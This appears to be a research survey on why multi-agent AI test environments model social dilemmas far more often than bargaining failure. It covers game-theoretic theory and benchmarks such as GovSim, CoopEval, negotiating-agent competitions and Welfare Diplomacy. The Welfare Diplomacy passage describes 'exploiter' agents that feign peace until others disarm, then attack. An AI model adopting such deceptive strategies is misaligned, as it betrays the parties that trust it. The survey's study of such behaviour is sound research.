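# Why test environments for bargaining failure are scarce compared with social dilemma benchmarks

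## Social dilemmas, bargaining problems and how bargaining breaks down

A bargaining failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Strikes, lawsuits that go to trial and wars are standard examples, because each uses up something the two sides could have divided. Economists and political scientists have studied the problem since the 1950s, and it also matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments may use AI systems to negotiate for them. Researchers in multi-agent learning, which trains several AI systems to act in a shared environment, study cooperation largely with test environments, which are simulated games that other groups can reuse. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Few are bargaining problems, in which several good agreements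 exist and the players want different ones. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) observed that the typical environment has a single cooperative outcome on which all agents can agree, while many real situations have several.

Social dilemmas and bargaining problems are both mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished the "efficiency" side of any negotiation, the search for changes that profit everyone, from the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. In one of his examples, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Neither driver wants a crash, and they only have to settle who backs up.

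### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares two small games. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

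| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gains a point by defecting, getting 0 instead of −1 if player 2 cooperates and −2 instead of −3 if player 2 defects. The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would get −1 instead of −2 if they both cooperated. It is clear what cooperating would mean in this game, and the difficulty is getting the players to do it.

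The second game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach (B) and the other Stravinsky (S).

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here B,B and S,S are both equilibria and both Pareto-optimal, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. The game is a bargaining problem because it has several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. It has no equivalent of defection, since a player who abandons either agreement alone reduces both payoffs to zero. The players can still miscoordinate in a third equilibrium, where they randomise independently and player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. They then choose different actions with probability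 5/9, and their average payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3 are lower for each of them than under either agreement.

The distinction between the two kinds of game is less clear when play repeats. Patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by punishing defection, and they can sustain lopsided arrangements in the same way. Suppose player 1 defects every fourth round and player 2 keeps cooperating. Player 1 then averages −0.75 and player 2 averages −1.5, so both do better than the −2 they would get from permanent defection. The repeated dilemma therefore also has many efficient equilibria that the players rank differently, although there is no impartial reason to choose a lopsided one.

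### Welfare functions

To make that remark precise, game theorists use welfare functions, which are rules for ranking outcomes for the group. Most of them refer to a disagreement point, the payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ that the parties get if they reach no agreement. In Bach or Stravinsky the natural choice is 0 for each. Write *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the players' payoffs from an agreement. The three main rules are then:

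- the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum *V*₁ + *V*₂
- the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smaller of the two gains, *V*₁ − *d*₁ and *V*₂ − *d*₂
- the Nash rule, which maximises the product (*V*₁ − *d*₁)(*V*₂ − *d*₂)

Besides the two pure agreements, the players can toss a coin they both see and go to whichever concert it lands on. If the coin lands on Bach with probability *q*, player 1's expected payoff is 2 + 2*q* and player 2's is 2 − *q*. Their product is 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*², which is largest at *q* = 1/2. The Nash rule therefore selects a fair coin, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

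| Agreement | Payoffs | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin between them | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each rule leads to a different row. The disagreement point also affects the result. If player 2 had an outside option worth 0.5, the Nash rule would give a coin that lands on Bach only one time in four.

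Mathematics does not settle which rule is right. When the set of feasible payoffs is convex, the Nash rule is the only one that is efficient, treats the players symmetrically, does not depend on the units of each player's payoff, and keeps the same choice when unchosen options are removed. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule lacks the last property but guarantees that nobody loses when there is more to share. In this game it happens to pick the same fair coin. The egalitarian rule offers that guarantee too, but it depends on the units. Stastny and colleagues note that no single rule can have every appealing property, and that experiments on which rule people prefer are inconclusive.

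In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all these rules recommend mutual cooperation. They also agree in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the agreements pay 3,2 and 2,3. Every impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, recommends a fair coin flip, which gives each player 2.5 on average. Asymmetry removes this easy answer, but it does not make every demand defensible. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two equilibria, which pay 15,10 and 1,11. No impartial rule supports a player who holds out for the second, because it has a lower total payoff, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less.

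### Private information

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when fighting is costly. If state A would defeat state B with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war. This bargaining range exists whenever the parties can divide the prize finely and do not enjoy risk. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal inside the range, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

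Fearon's first answer is private information, something that one party knows and the other does not. For example, A and B dispute a prize of 100, and if they fight, each wins all of it with probability one half. Fighting costs A 10. It costs B either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A. It is worth 40 to B if B's cost of fighting is low and 10 if that cost is high. The only offers to B worth considering are 10 and 40, because anything in between is too low for a low-cost B and more than a high-cost B needs.

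| A offers B | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 40 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | B accepts, A keeps 60 | 60 |
| 10 | B fights, A expects 40 | B accepts, A keeps 90 | 65 |

A rational A offers 10 and accepts breakdown half the time. Each breakdown destroys 20, 10 from each side, although any split that gave B between 40 and 60 would have left both better off than fighting. On average, A gains 5 from the gamble and B loses 15, so 10 is wasted. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer is safer but leaves less for the side that makes it. A would instead play safe if the chance of a high-cost opponent were below two in five, or if A's own cost of fighting were above 20.

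A cannot learn B's cost by asking, because a B that admits to a high cost will get an offer of 10 and a B that claims a low cost will get 40, so both types claim a low cost. Fearon proves a general version of this for talk that does not itself affect payoffs. A signal carries information only if a less resolute party would not want to send it, and in a crisis such signals (mobilising troops, for instance) can raise the risk of war. Disclosure can also destroy the advantage that it reveals. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. If Japan had corrected the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

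Misjudged odds can close the bargaining range. If A and B were each certain of victory, each would expect 90 from fighting, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from something one of them is hiding. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this problem to be severe between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. The mechanism needs only two types of opponent and one offer, which makes it the easiest of the three routes to write down. In a well-known related result in economics, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that hidden valuations can rule out fully efficient trade.

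But private information cannot explain every breakdown. Powell points out that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet the fighting continues.

### Commitment

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later actions that others can observe. Bargaining can fail because the parties have too little ability to commit, or because they commit too freely.

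The first problem is that one side may later have a reason to break a deal that both prefer to conflict. Suppose B is strong now and A will be strong next year. A can promise B a permanent, generous share, but B knows that A will be able to demand more next year. B may therefore fight while it is still strong, even if neither side has private information. In Powell's version of the model, a patient declining state prefers war once the gain from fighting now instead of later exceeds what fighting destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of a little over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, long civil wars and disputes over strategic territory. His general condition for breakdown is that power shifts by more in one period than the surplus from agreement can cover.

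Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. Two states that dispute an indivisible territory could award it by a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand the territory over. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, a coin toss needs no enforcement, because once it has picked a concert, neither player gains by going to the other one. To study broken promises, a designer has to build a game in which the loser of the toss can profit by ignoring it.

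Schelling wrote about the second trouble, arguing that a bargainer gains by visibly giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, then a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000, and the seller can see that he will refuse it. The seller's best reply is to sell at $16,000, unless the seller has already made a similar commitment to $19,000. Schelling imagines the two bargaining by letter, where each commitment binds once signed but the other side doesn't learn of it until the letter arrives. They may both sign, and then there is no sale, although each followed a sensible plan. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid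 and military negotiations.

Later theorists have quantified this risk. In the model of *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, each attempt at commitment succeeds with some probability *q* below one. Both players attempt it, and conflict follows with probability *q*². If four attempts in five succeed, conflict occurs 64% of the time. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, lets players back down if they accept a penalty. The outcome is either immediate agreement or a delay, in which the players make incompatible demands until one concedes. Breakdown is temporary, but the delay still wastes part of what there was to share.

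### Normative disagreement

Bargaining can also fail between parties who hide nothing and have no wish to cheat. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash between agents that follow different but defensible rules for choosing among efficient outcomes. Suppose two companies separately train negotiating systems, which then play asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. One company trained player 1 to maximize the sum of the payoffs, so player 1 chooses B. The other trained player 2 to maximize the smaller payoff, so player 2 chooses S, and both players get nothing.

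Bargaining can fail this way without greed. If the players swap rules, player 1 plays S out of concern for the worse-off party, while player 2 plays B to maximize the total payoff. Each chooses the concert the other prefers, and both still get nothing. The 2021 experiments by Stastny and colleagues produced failures of this kind in trained agents.

Powell gives a reason to doubt this route in a footnote. He considers the idea, which he credits to Fearon, that wars might come from games with several equilibria, only some of them peaceful. He finds it weak because, without a theory of how players select an equilibrium, it is unclear why they would settle on one that is worse for everyone. This objection is fair for states that can talk and revise their plans, but weaker for systems whose behaviour their developers fixed before the meeting. Such systems can end up at B against S, which is not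 an equilibrium, because each carries out its half of a different equilibrium.

Such systems could learn to adapt to each other, and that would be enough in a game of pure coordination, where the players do not care which agreement they reach. In a bargaining problem, however, an agent that will accept any efficient outcome encourages its partner to insist on the one the partner likes best. The agent's resulting loss is its exploitability. Schelling's focal points, solutions so conspicuous that each side expects the other to see them, help in symmetric games, where an equal split stands out, but asymmetric games may not have any.

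### How to recognise a testbed for bargaining failure

Existing classifications of AI risk do not set bargaining failure apart as a single category. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, put social dilemmas under the heading of conflict between agents with different goals. They list bargaining as an instance of information asymmetry, and they place threats and mistaken commitments under commitment and trust. A search for environments by name will therefore miss some and turn up others that contain no bargaining problem. It is safer to look at how the game works. Four features are relevant:

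- **Conflicting efficient outcomes.** The game has at least two efficient agreements that the players rank differently, and preferably some on which the standard welfare functions disagree.
- **Hidden information.** At least one player knows something that affects which deals are acceptable, such as its valuation or its cost of conflict, and has a reason to misstate it.
- **Available commitments.** Players can bind themselves in a way that others observe, or the rules make it possible to break a deal, so that the lack of binding promises has consequences.
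- **Costly breakdown between separately trained agents.** Failure to agree destroys value, and the tester measures it in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Self-play, which pairs agents that trained together, can hide the problem, because such partners have usually settled on the same agreement during training.

Few environments need all four. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no hidden information or special commitment device, yet it is enough to produce normative disagreement when separately trained agents meet. The fighting-cost example contains no commitments, and adding them would only obscure why A takes the gamble. The list is this report's own set of criteria, not an established definition.

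## What test environments exist on each side

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, rely on a small set of social dilemmas. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes five representative tasks for agents with mixed motives: Coin Game, Clean Up, Commons Harvest, Level-Based Foraging and Melting Pot, a Google DeepMind suite that includes versions of the first three. It lists no separate negotiation environment. Researchers had tested most of the mixed-motive methods in the review on both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Leibo also led Melting Pot, so the list may favour that line of research, but it fits what Stastny and colleagues had observed two years earlier.

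### Coin Game, Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In these three games, agents move around a two-dimensional grid and collect coins or apples. Coin Game gives each player a colour. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. If both pick up everything, each gains 1 for every coin it takes and loses an average of 1 for every coin the other takes, so the expected reward is zero, and both do better if they pick up only coins of their own colour.

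In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard fed by a river. Pollution builds up in the river, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. Any agent can clean the river, but it picks no apples while cleaning, and the others share the benefit. In Commons Harvest, new apples appear faster where other apples remain nearby, and never in a patch the agents have stripped bare.

Clean Up raises a distribution problem, because someone has to clean and everyone would rather harvest. But the agents are alike, so taking turns is an obvious fair arrangement, much as a coin flip is in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The usual measures also would not distinguish a dispute over who cleans from free-riding. According to Du and colleagues, studies of mixed-motive methods all report the group's total or average reward, and some also report equality or sustainability.

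Researchers in this area already use commitment to stop free-riding. Du and colleagues list five methods that let agents sign contracts or trade shares of their future rewards, so that one agent can, for example, pay another to clean the river.

### GovSim

A second group of commons games tests language models. The first of these was GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Its three scenarios, a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, share the same underlying arithmetic. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely.

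A group survives if the resource lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and groups of the best, GPT-4o, survived in 53.3% of runs. That score is now mainly of historical interest. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of the agents' dialogue was negotiation.

GovSim contains some bargaining, because agents will rank different ways of sharing a sustainable catch differently. Five catches of 10 tons keep the lake full, and so do one catch of 14 and four of 9. Both splits give the same survival rate, and only a separate equality score distinguishes them. All five agents run on the same model and receive the same instructions, which makes the equal split easy to find. In one variation, a newcomer that also ran on GPT-4o but was instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established agents, and survival fell to 33.3%.

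Other researchers have reused the environment. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisits the original experiments. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. Each of Rehm's agents also needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

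One of Rehm's scenarios comes close to a bargaining problem. The lake's capacity shrinks until it yields only 28 tons a month, while five agents need 35. Unless the group has savings, someone has to leave or starve, and each agent would prefer it to be someone else. Only 2.5% of the self-governing groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but majority votes passed only 3.4% of them. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start, the success rate rose to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share the reserve. The scenario suggests that a designer can turn a commons game into a dispute over distribution by changing a few numbers, though it is not a pure case of bargaining failure, since the member who leaves may gain nothing from the deal.

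### CoopEval

The most systematic recent comparison on the social dilemma side is CoopEval. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four games, with and without rules designed to help them cooperate:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Equal prices pay out as named. Otherwise both players receive the lower price, plus $2 for whoever named it and minus $2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
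- **Trust Game.** If the first player invests and the second shares the returns, both get 10. If the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second 20.
- **Public Goods Game.** Three players decide whether to contribute. They get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does, but a lone free-rider gets 2.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Repetition lets the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. With reputation, players get new partners and see those partners' past behaviour. Mediation lets players delegate their choice to a third party whose plan is public. Contracts require payments between players based on their actions.

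To see why contracts work, suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting yields 1 because the two fines cancel out. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, though repetition and the fuller version of reputation require future rounds to be likely enough.

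In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant universal cooperation. They also simulated a population in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | not applicable |
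| Reputation, direct history only | 0.321 | not applicable |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies to these implementations, because the team tried only one or two versions of each mechanism.

CoopEval matters here because it combines enforceable commitments with cross-play. Every model played every other model, including those from other companies, which come from separate training runs. It also unintentionally creates a bargaining problem. The contract above gives both players 2. Another contract could add a payment of 0.5 from player 2 to player 1 whenever both cooperate, for payoffs of 2.5 and 1.5. Both contracts are efficient and better for both players than mutual defection, but the players rank them differently.

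The procedure for choosing a contract hides most of this conflict. Each player proposes a contract and votes for every proposal it approves of, with ties broken at random. The players then decide whether to accept the winner. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Payoffs under contracts still differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. CoopEval records this as a difference in performance and has no separate score for disagreement over who should pay whom.

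Social dilemmas are common in research on cooperation but not prominent in AI evaluation as a whole. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboard sites and identified only two on multi-agent systems. Existing language-model contests, such as the 2024 Concordia contest, have also focused on social dilemmas.

### Automated negotiation since 2010

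Anyone who looks only at reinforcement learning will overestimate the shortage. A separate research community has been building negotiating agents for much longer, and its main shared test is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The competition began in 2010 with 7 participants and has since attracted more than 850, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 competition drew 142 researchers in 42 teams. The organisers publish all the agents' code, so later researchers can test against them.

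A typical problem has several issues, such as salary and days in the office, each with a set of possible values. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that each agent has private preferences over the combinations, and that these preferences stay fixed during the negotiation. The agents take turns making offers, and each can accept, make a counteroffer or walk away. Each agent plays against agents from other teams in a round-robin tournament. In 2025, bilateral league scores reflected each agent's own payoff and how far its deals were from the one favoured by the Nash rule.

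These features cover much of what a testbed for bargaining failure needs. The parties want different deals, do not know each other's preferences, come from different developers, and gain nothing from the negotiation if it collapses. The 2025 bilateral league added scenarios in which one agent negotiated with several others in turn. In the job hunt scenario, a candidate bargained with a series of employers and kept the best deal.

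The competition's Supply Chain Management League adds binding contracts. Agents run factories and negotiate with suppliers and customers at the same time over price and quantity, and in one of the two tracks also over delivery dates. A factory that fails to honour a contract pays a penalty, and the league ranks agents by profit. The league therefore has conflicting interests, enforceable contracts, penalties for shortfalls and separately built agents, which is a serious objection to the idea that nobody has combined these features.

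Most of the agents, however, were written by hand rather than trained. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most entries, including winners, follow fixed rules. This has begun to change. In 2025, an agent trained by reinforcement learning tied for first place in the bilateral league, and the supply-chain organisers released standard interfaces for training such agents. But the winners of the supply-chain league relied on hand-written rules for the second year running.

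### Negotiation in natural language

Research on negotiation in ordinary language has also produced shared tasks. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) traces them from Deal or No Deal, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, to the CraigslistBargain dataset of 2018 and later collections. *AgreeMate* (2024) describes the first two. In Deal or No Deal, the parties divide a set of items without seeing each other's reward functions. CraigslistBargain contains more than 6,000 dialogues in which people haggle over goods from online advertisements, with buyers aiming for 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. Both are mainly collections of human dialogues, so they are better suited to training a negotiator than to studying how two trained systems negotiate with each other.

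Abdelnabi and colleagues moved to larger groups with their scoreable games, which they adapted from exercises for teaching negotiation. *Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the work. By default, six parties discuss five issues over 24 rounds. Each party has a private table that scores any deal out of 100, and a minimum score below which it should refuse. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including both parties with a veto. The instructions can make a party cooperative, greedy or intent on preventing any agreement.

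Failure is easy to define in these games, but in their reproduction, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found problems with how the original code measured it. If the leading party made no valid proposal in the last round, the code used that party's last valid proposal instead, which inflated the rate of final agreements. The code also lowered the leading party's minimum by 10 points without a clear justification. After correcting the first error, the researchers found that models performed inconsistently across games, so the benchmark did not clearly rank their ability. They also calculated utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare for the deals to check whether the group had succeeded at one party's expense.

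The number of negotiation benchmarks for language models has grown quickly since 2024. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, name seven benchmarks or evaluations from 2024 onwards that include negotiation, and they add one of their own. Four more bring the total to twelve:

- *MultiAgentBench* (2025) includes bargaining between buyers and sellers over 100 products.
- *PieArena* (2026) uses negotiation scenarios from business schools.
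- *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament that mixes rule-based, learned and language-model negotiators.
- Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built games around binding partial commitments.

This is a minimum because it covers only one paper's review of earlier work and five other benchmarks, without a systematic search. Still, it rules out a general shortage of negotiation tasks.

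One of the seven, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), is especially relevant. It presents a benchmark in which a buyer and a seller exchange free messages but make binding offers through a separate channel, so a program can calculate the payoffs without interpreting the conversation. The benchmark combines private information with cross-play, since every model plays every other in both roles.

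Even when many bargaining tasks are available, they may produce few failures. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 bargaining trials per condition with each of two models. Free conversation led to agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93.3% with the other, and a structured protocol raised both to 100%. The difference between the models had looked much larger before the researchers corrected errors in the program that detected agreements. A third task, dividing goods among three parties, succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the researchers treat that as a failed experiment. Two models and one kind of bargaining task are a small sample. Still, when nearly every trial ends in a deal, researchers can use the task to compare how well agents negotiate, but they can learn little from it about why negotiations collapse.

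### Diplomacy, Welfare Diplomacy and other hybrids

Some environments, such as the board game Diplomacy, do not fit clearly on either side. Seven players control European powers, negotiate in private, make non-binding promises and compete for territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that the game is zero-sum for the seven players together. No outcome can therefore be worse for all of them, although smaller groups of players can still face bargaining problems among themselves.

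Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of Diplomacy, has no single winner. Each year, players score the number of supply centres they control minus the number of military units they keep. A country with five centres and two units earns 3 points that year. All the players can gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to attack, so the game resembles a social dilemma.

Welfare Diplomacy contains a bargaining problem by design. Mukobi and colleagues made this one of their three requirements and proved that a simplified version of the game meets it. In that version, seven players share a small board, and two of them border the same unclaimed province. In one equilibrium the first of these neighbours takes the province, in another the second does, and everyone disarms in both. Both equilibria are efficient, but the two neighbours prefer different ones. The researchers expect similar conflicts on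 the full board, for example between Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy over supply centres in the Balkans, but they did not prove this.

The experiments first put the same language model in all seven seats and measured Nash welfare, which was highest for GPT-4. They then gave one or two seats to exploiters, which behaved peacefully until the others had disarmed and then seized territory using a policy trained on ordinary Diplomacy. An exploiter benefited even when it was the only one, and the other agents kept assuming its motives were peaceful long after it had begun to attack. The experiments therefore measured self-play performance and exploitability, but not how often separately trained agents would fail to settle who gets a contested province.

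RICE-N combines a model of the climate and the economy with a stage in which the parties negotiate policy commitments. Benac and colleagues observe that such environments make it hard to separate the effect of the negotiation from the rest of the simulation.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is closer to the social dilemma benchmarks than to tests of bargaining failure. Its 20 environments are based on theories of firms that cooperate to create value and compete to divide it. They cover interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity, and Pant and Yu calibrated four of them to real cases, including Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels. In every environment, an agent's action is a single number that sets how much it cooperates. The agent cannot propose a division of the gains that another agent could refuse.

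### Comparison by feature

The table classifies environments by the four features from the previous section. Its rows are a selection of widely used environments and likely candidates, so their proportions are not an estimate for the whole field. The last column gives the source for each row, which for the grid worlds, Deal or No Deal, the scoreable games, Diplomacy and RICE-N is a later paper that describes the environment. A dash means no classification.

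| Environment | Conflicting efficient outcomes | Hidden information | Commitment | Costly breakdown and cross-play | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, Clean Up, Commons Harvest | Weak: players are alike | No private payoffs | Only as an added mechanism | Costly; cross-play in Melting Pot versions | Du and colleagues |
| GovSim | Weak: an equal split stands out | No private payoffs | Promises can be broken | Costly; one model in all seats | Piatti and colleagues |
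| CoopEval | Weak: only in the choice of contract or mediator | No | Yes: contracts and mediators | Yes | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Coopetition-Gym | Partly: firms compete over shares | – | No contracts among the actions | – | Pant and Yu |
| Negotiating agents competition, bilateral league | Yes | Yes | Only accepted deals bind | Yes; mostly hand-written agents | Aydoğan and colleagues; *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* |
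| Supply-chain league | Yes | – | Yes: penalties for breach | Yes; mostly hand-written agents | Aydoğan and colleagues |
| Deal or No Deal | Yes | Yes | – | Mainly human dialogues | *AgreeMate* |
| Scoreable games | Yes | Yes | No binding offers before the final deal | Costly; scores compare one model at a time | Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
| Bilateral trade benchmark | Yes | Yes | Binding offers | Yes | *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* |
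| Diplomacy | Only within smaller groups | Private messages | Promises can be broken | No loss shared by all players | Mukobi and colleagues |
| Welfare Diplomacy | Yes: proved on a small board | Private messages, public scores | Promises can be broken | Costly; self-play and exploiters | Mukobi and colleagues |
| RICE-N | Likely: regions share the cost of climate policy | – | Yes: policy commitments | – | Benac and colleagues |

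Some test environments already combine commitment, costly breakdown and separately developed partners. CoopEval has all three, but its scoring uses universal cooperation as the target. The supply-chain league has all three along with a direct conflict over prices, and the bilateral trade benchmark comes close. The gap is therefore narrower than the absence of this combination, and it has three parts.

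First, the commitments mostly come too late. In the competition and the trade benchmark, they bind a party to an offer or to a deal that the other side has accepted. Nothing in the table clearly allows a commitment like the one Schelling's house buyer made before the seller replied. Benac and colleagues likewise find that most existing benchmarks concern a final outcome and use offers that bind nobody until the other side accepts.

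Second, the agents usually pursue their own payoffs, which is reasonable for a haggling contest but leaves out normative disagreement. The welfare scores that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added can show that a deal does well by one rule and badly by another, but adding them does not make the negotiators follow different rules.

Third, few of the scores isolate the loss from failing to agree. Profit in the supply-chain league depends on production and storage costs as well as bargaining, and a factory that breaks off talks with one supplier may buy from another. In the bilateral league, an agent's average payoff reflects both the deals it missed and the poor deals it accepted. A test of bargaining failure would have to report how much value the parties lost by not reaching an agreement, and preferably why they failed to reach one.

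The shortage is more basic for agents trained by reinforcement learning, since the standard list in Du and colleagues' review contains no dedicated negotiation task. Welfare Diplomacy already has suitable rules. It mainly lacks an experiment that has different models play each other and records what they lose when two of them claim the same province. Mukobi and colleagues recommended testing against a wider range of agents, but their budget allowed only five games per condition because most games used more than three million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

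## Why scoring is hard when several outcomes are defensible

A benchmark ranks systems, so its designer has to decide which results count as better. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because every impartial welfare function recommends mutual cooperation and the group's total payoff can serve as the score. In a bargaining problem, impartial people can defend several agreements. A simple example is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the two agreements give the players payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the score were the total payoff, the second agreement would get 4 out of 5, even though neither player could do better without the other doing worse, and the agents may have followed a rule that protects the worse-off player. If the score were the smaller payoff, the first agreement would get 1 out of 2.

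Announcing one rule in advance would remove the disagreement the test was built to measure, because developers who wanted a good score would train their agents on that rule and the agents would agree with each other. Outside the test, companies and governments could still follow different rules. On this explanation, researchers have built many social dilemmas but few bargaining problems because bargaining problems lack the right answer that social dilemmas have.

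In their 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues had to deal with the scoring problem as soon as they built two bargaining environments. They wrote that no single welfare function should measure success, because the agents might disagree about which welfare function to use. They did not offer this problem as the reason why such environments are scarce.

### The 2021 environments and algorithms

Stastny and colleagues compared four environments, two of them existing social dilemmas and two of them new.

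| Environment | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

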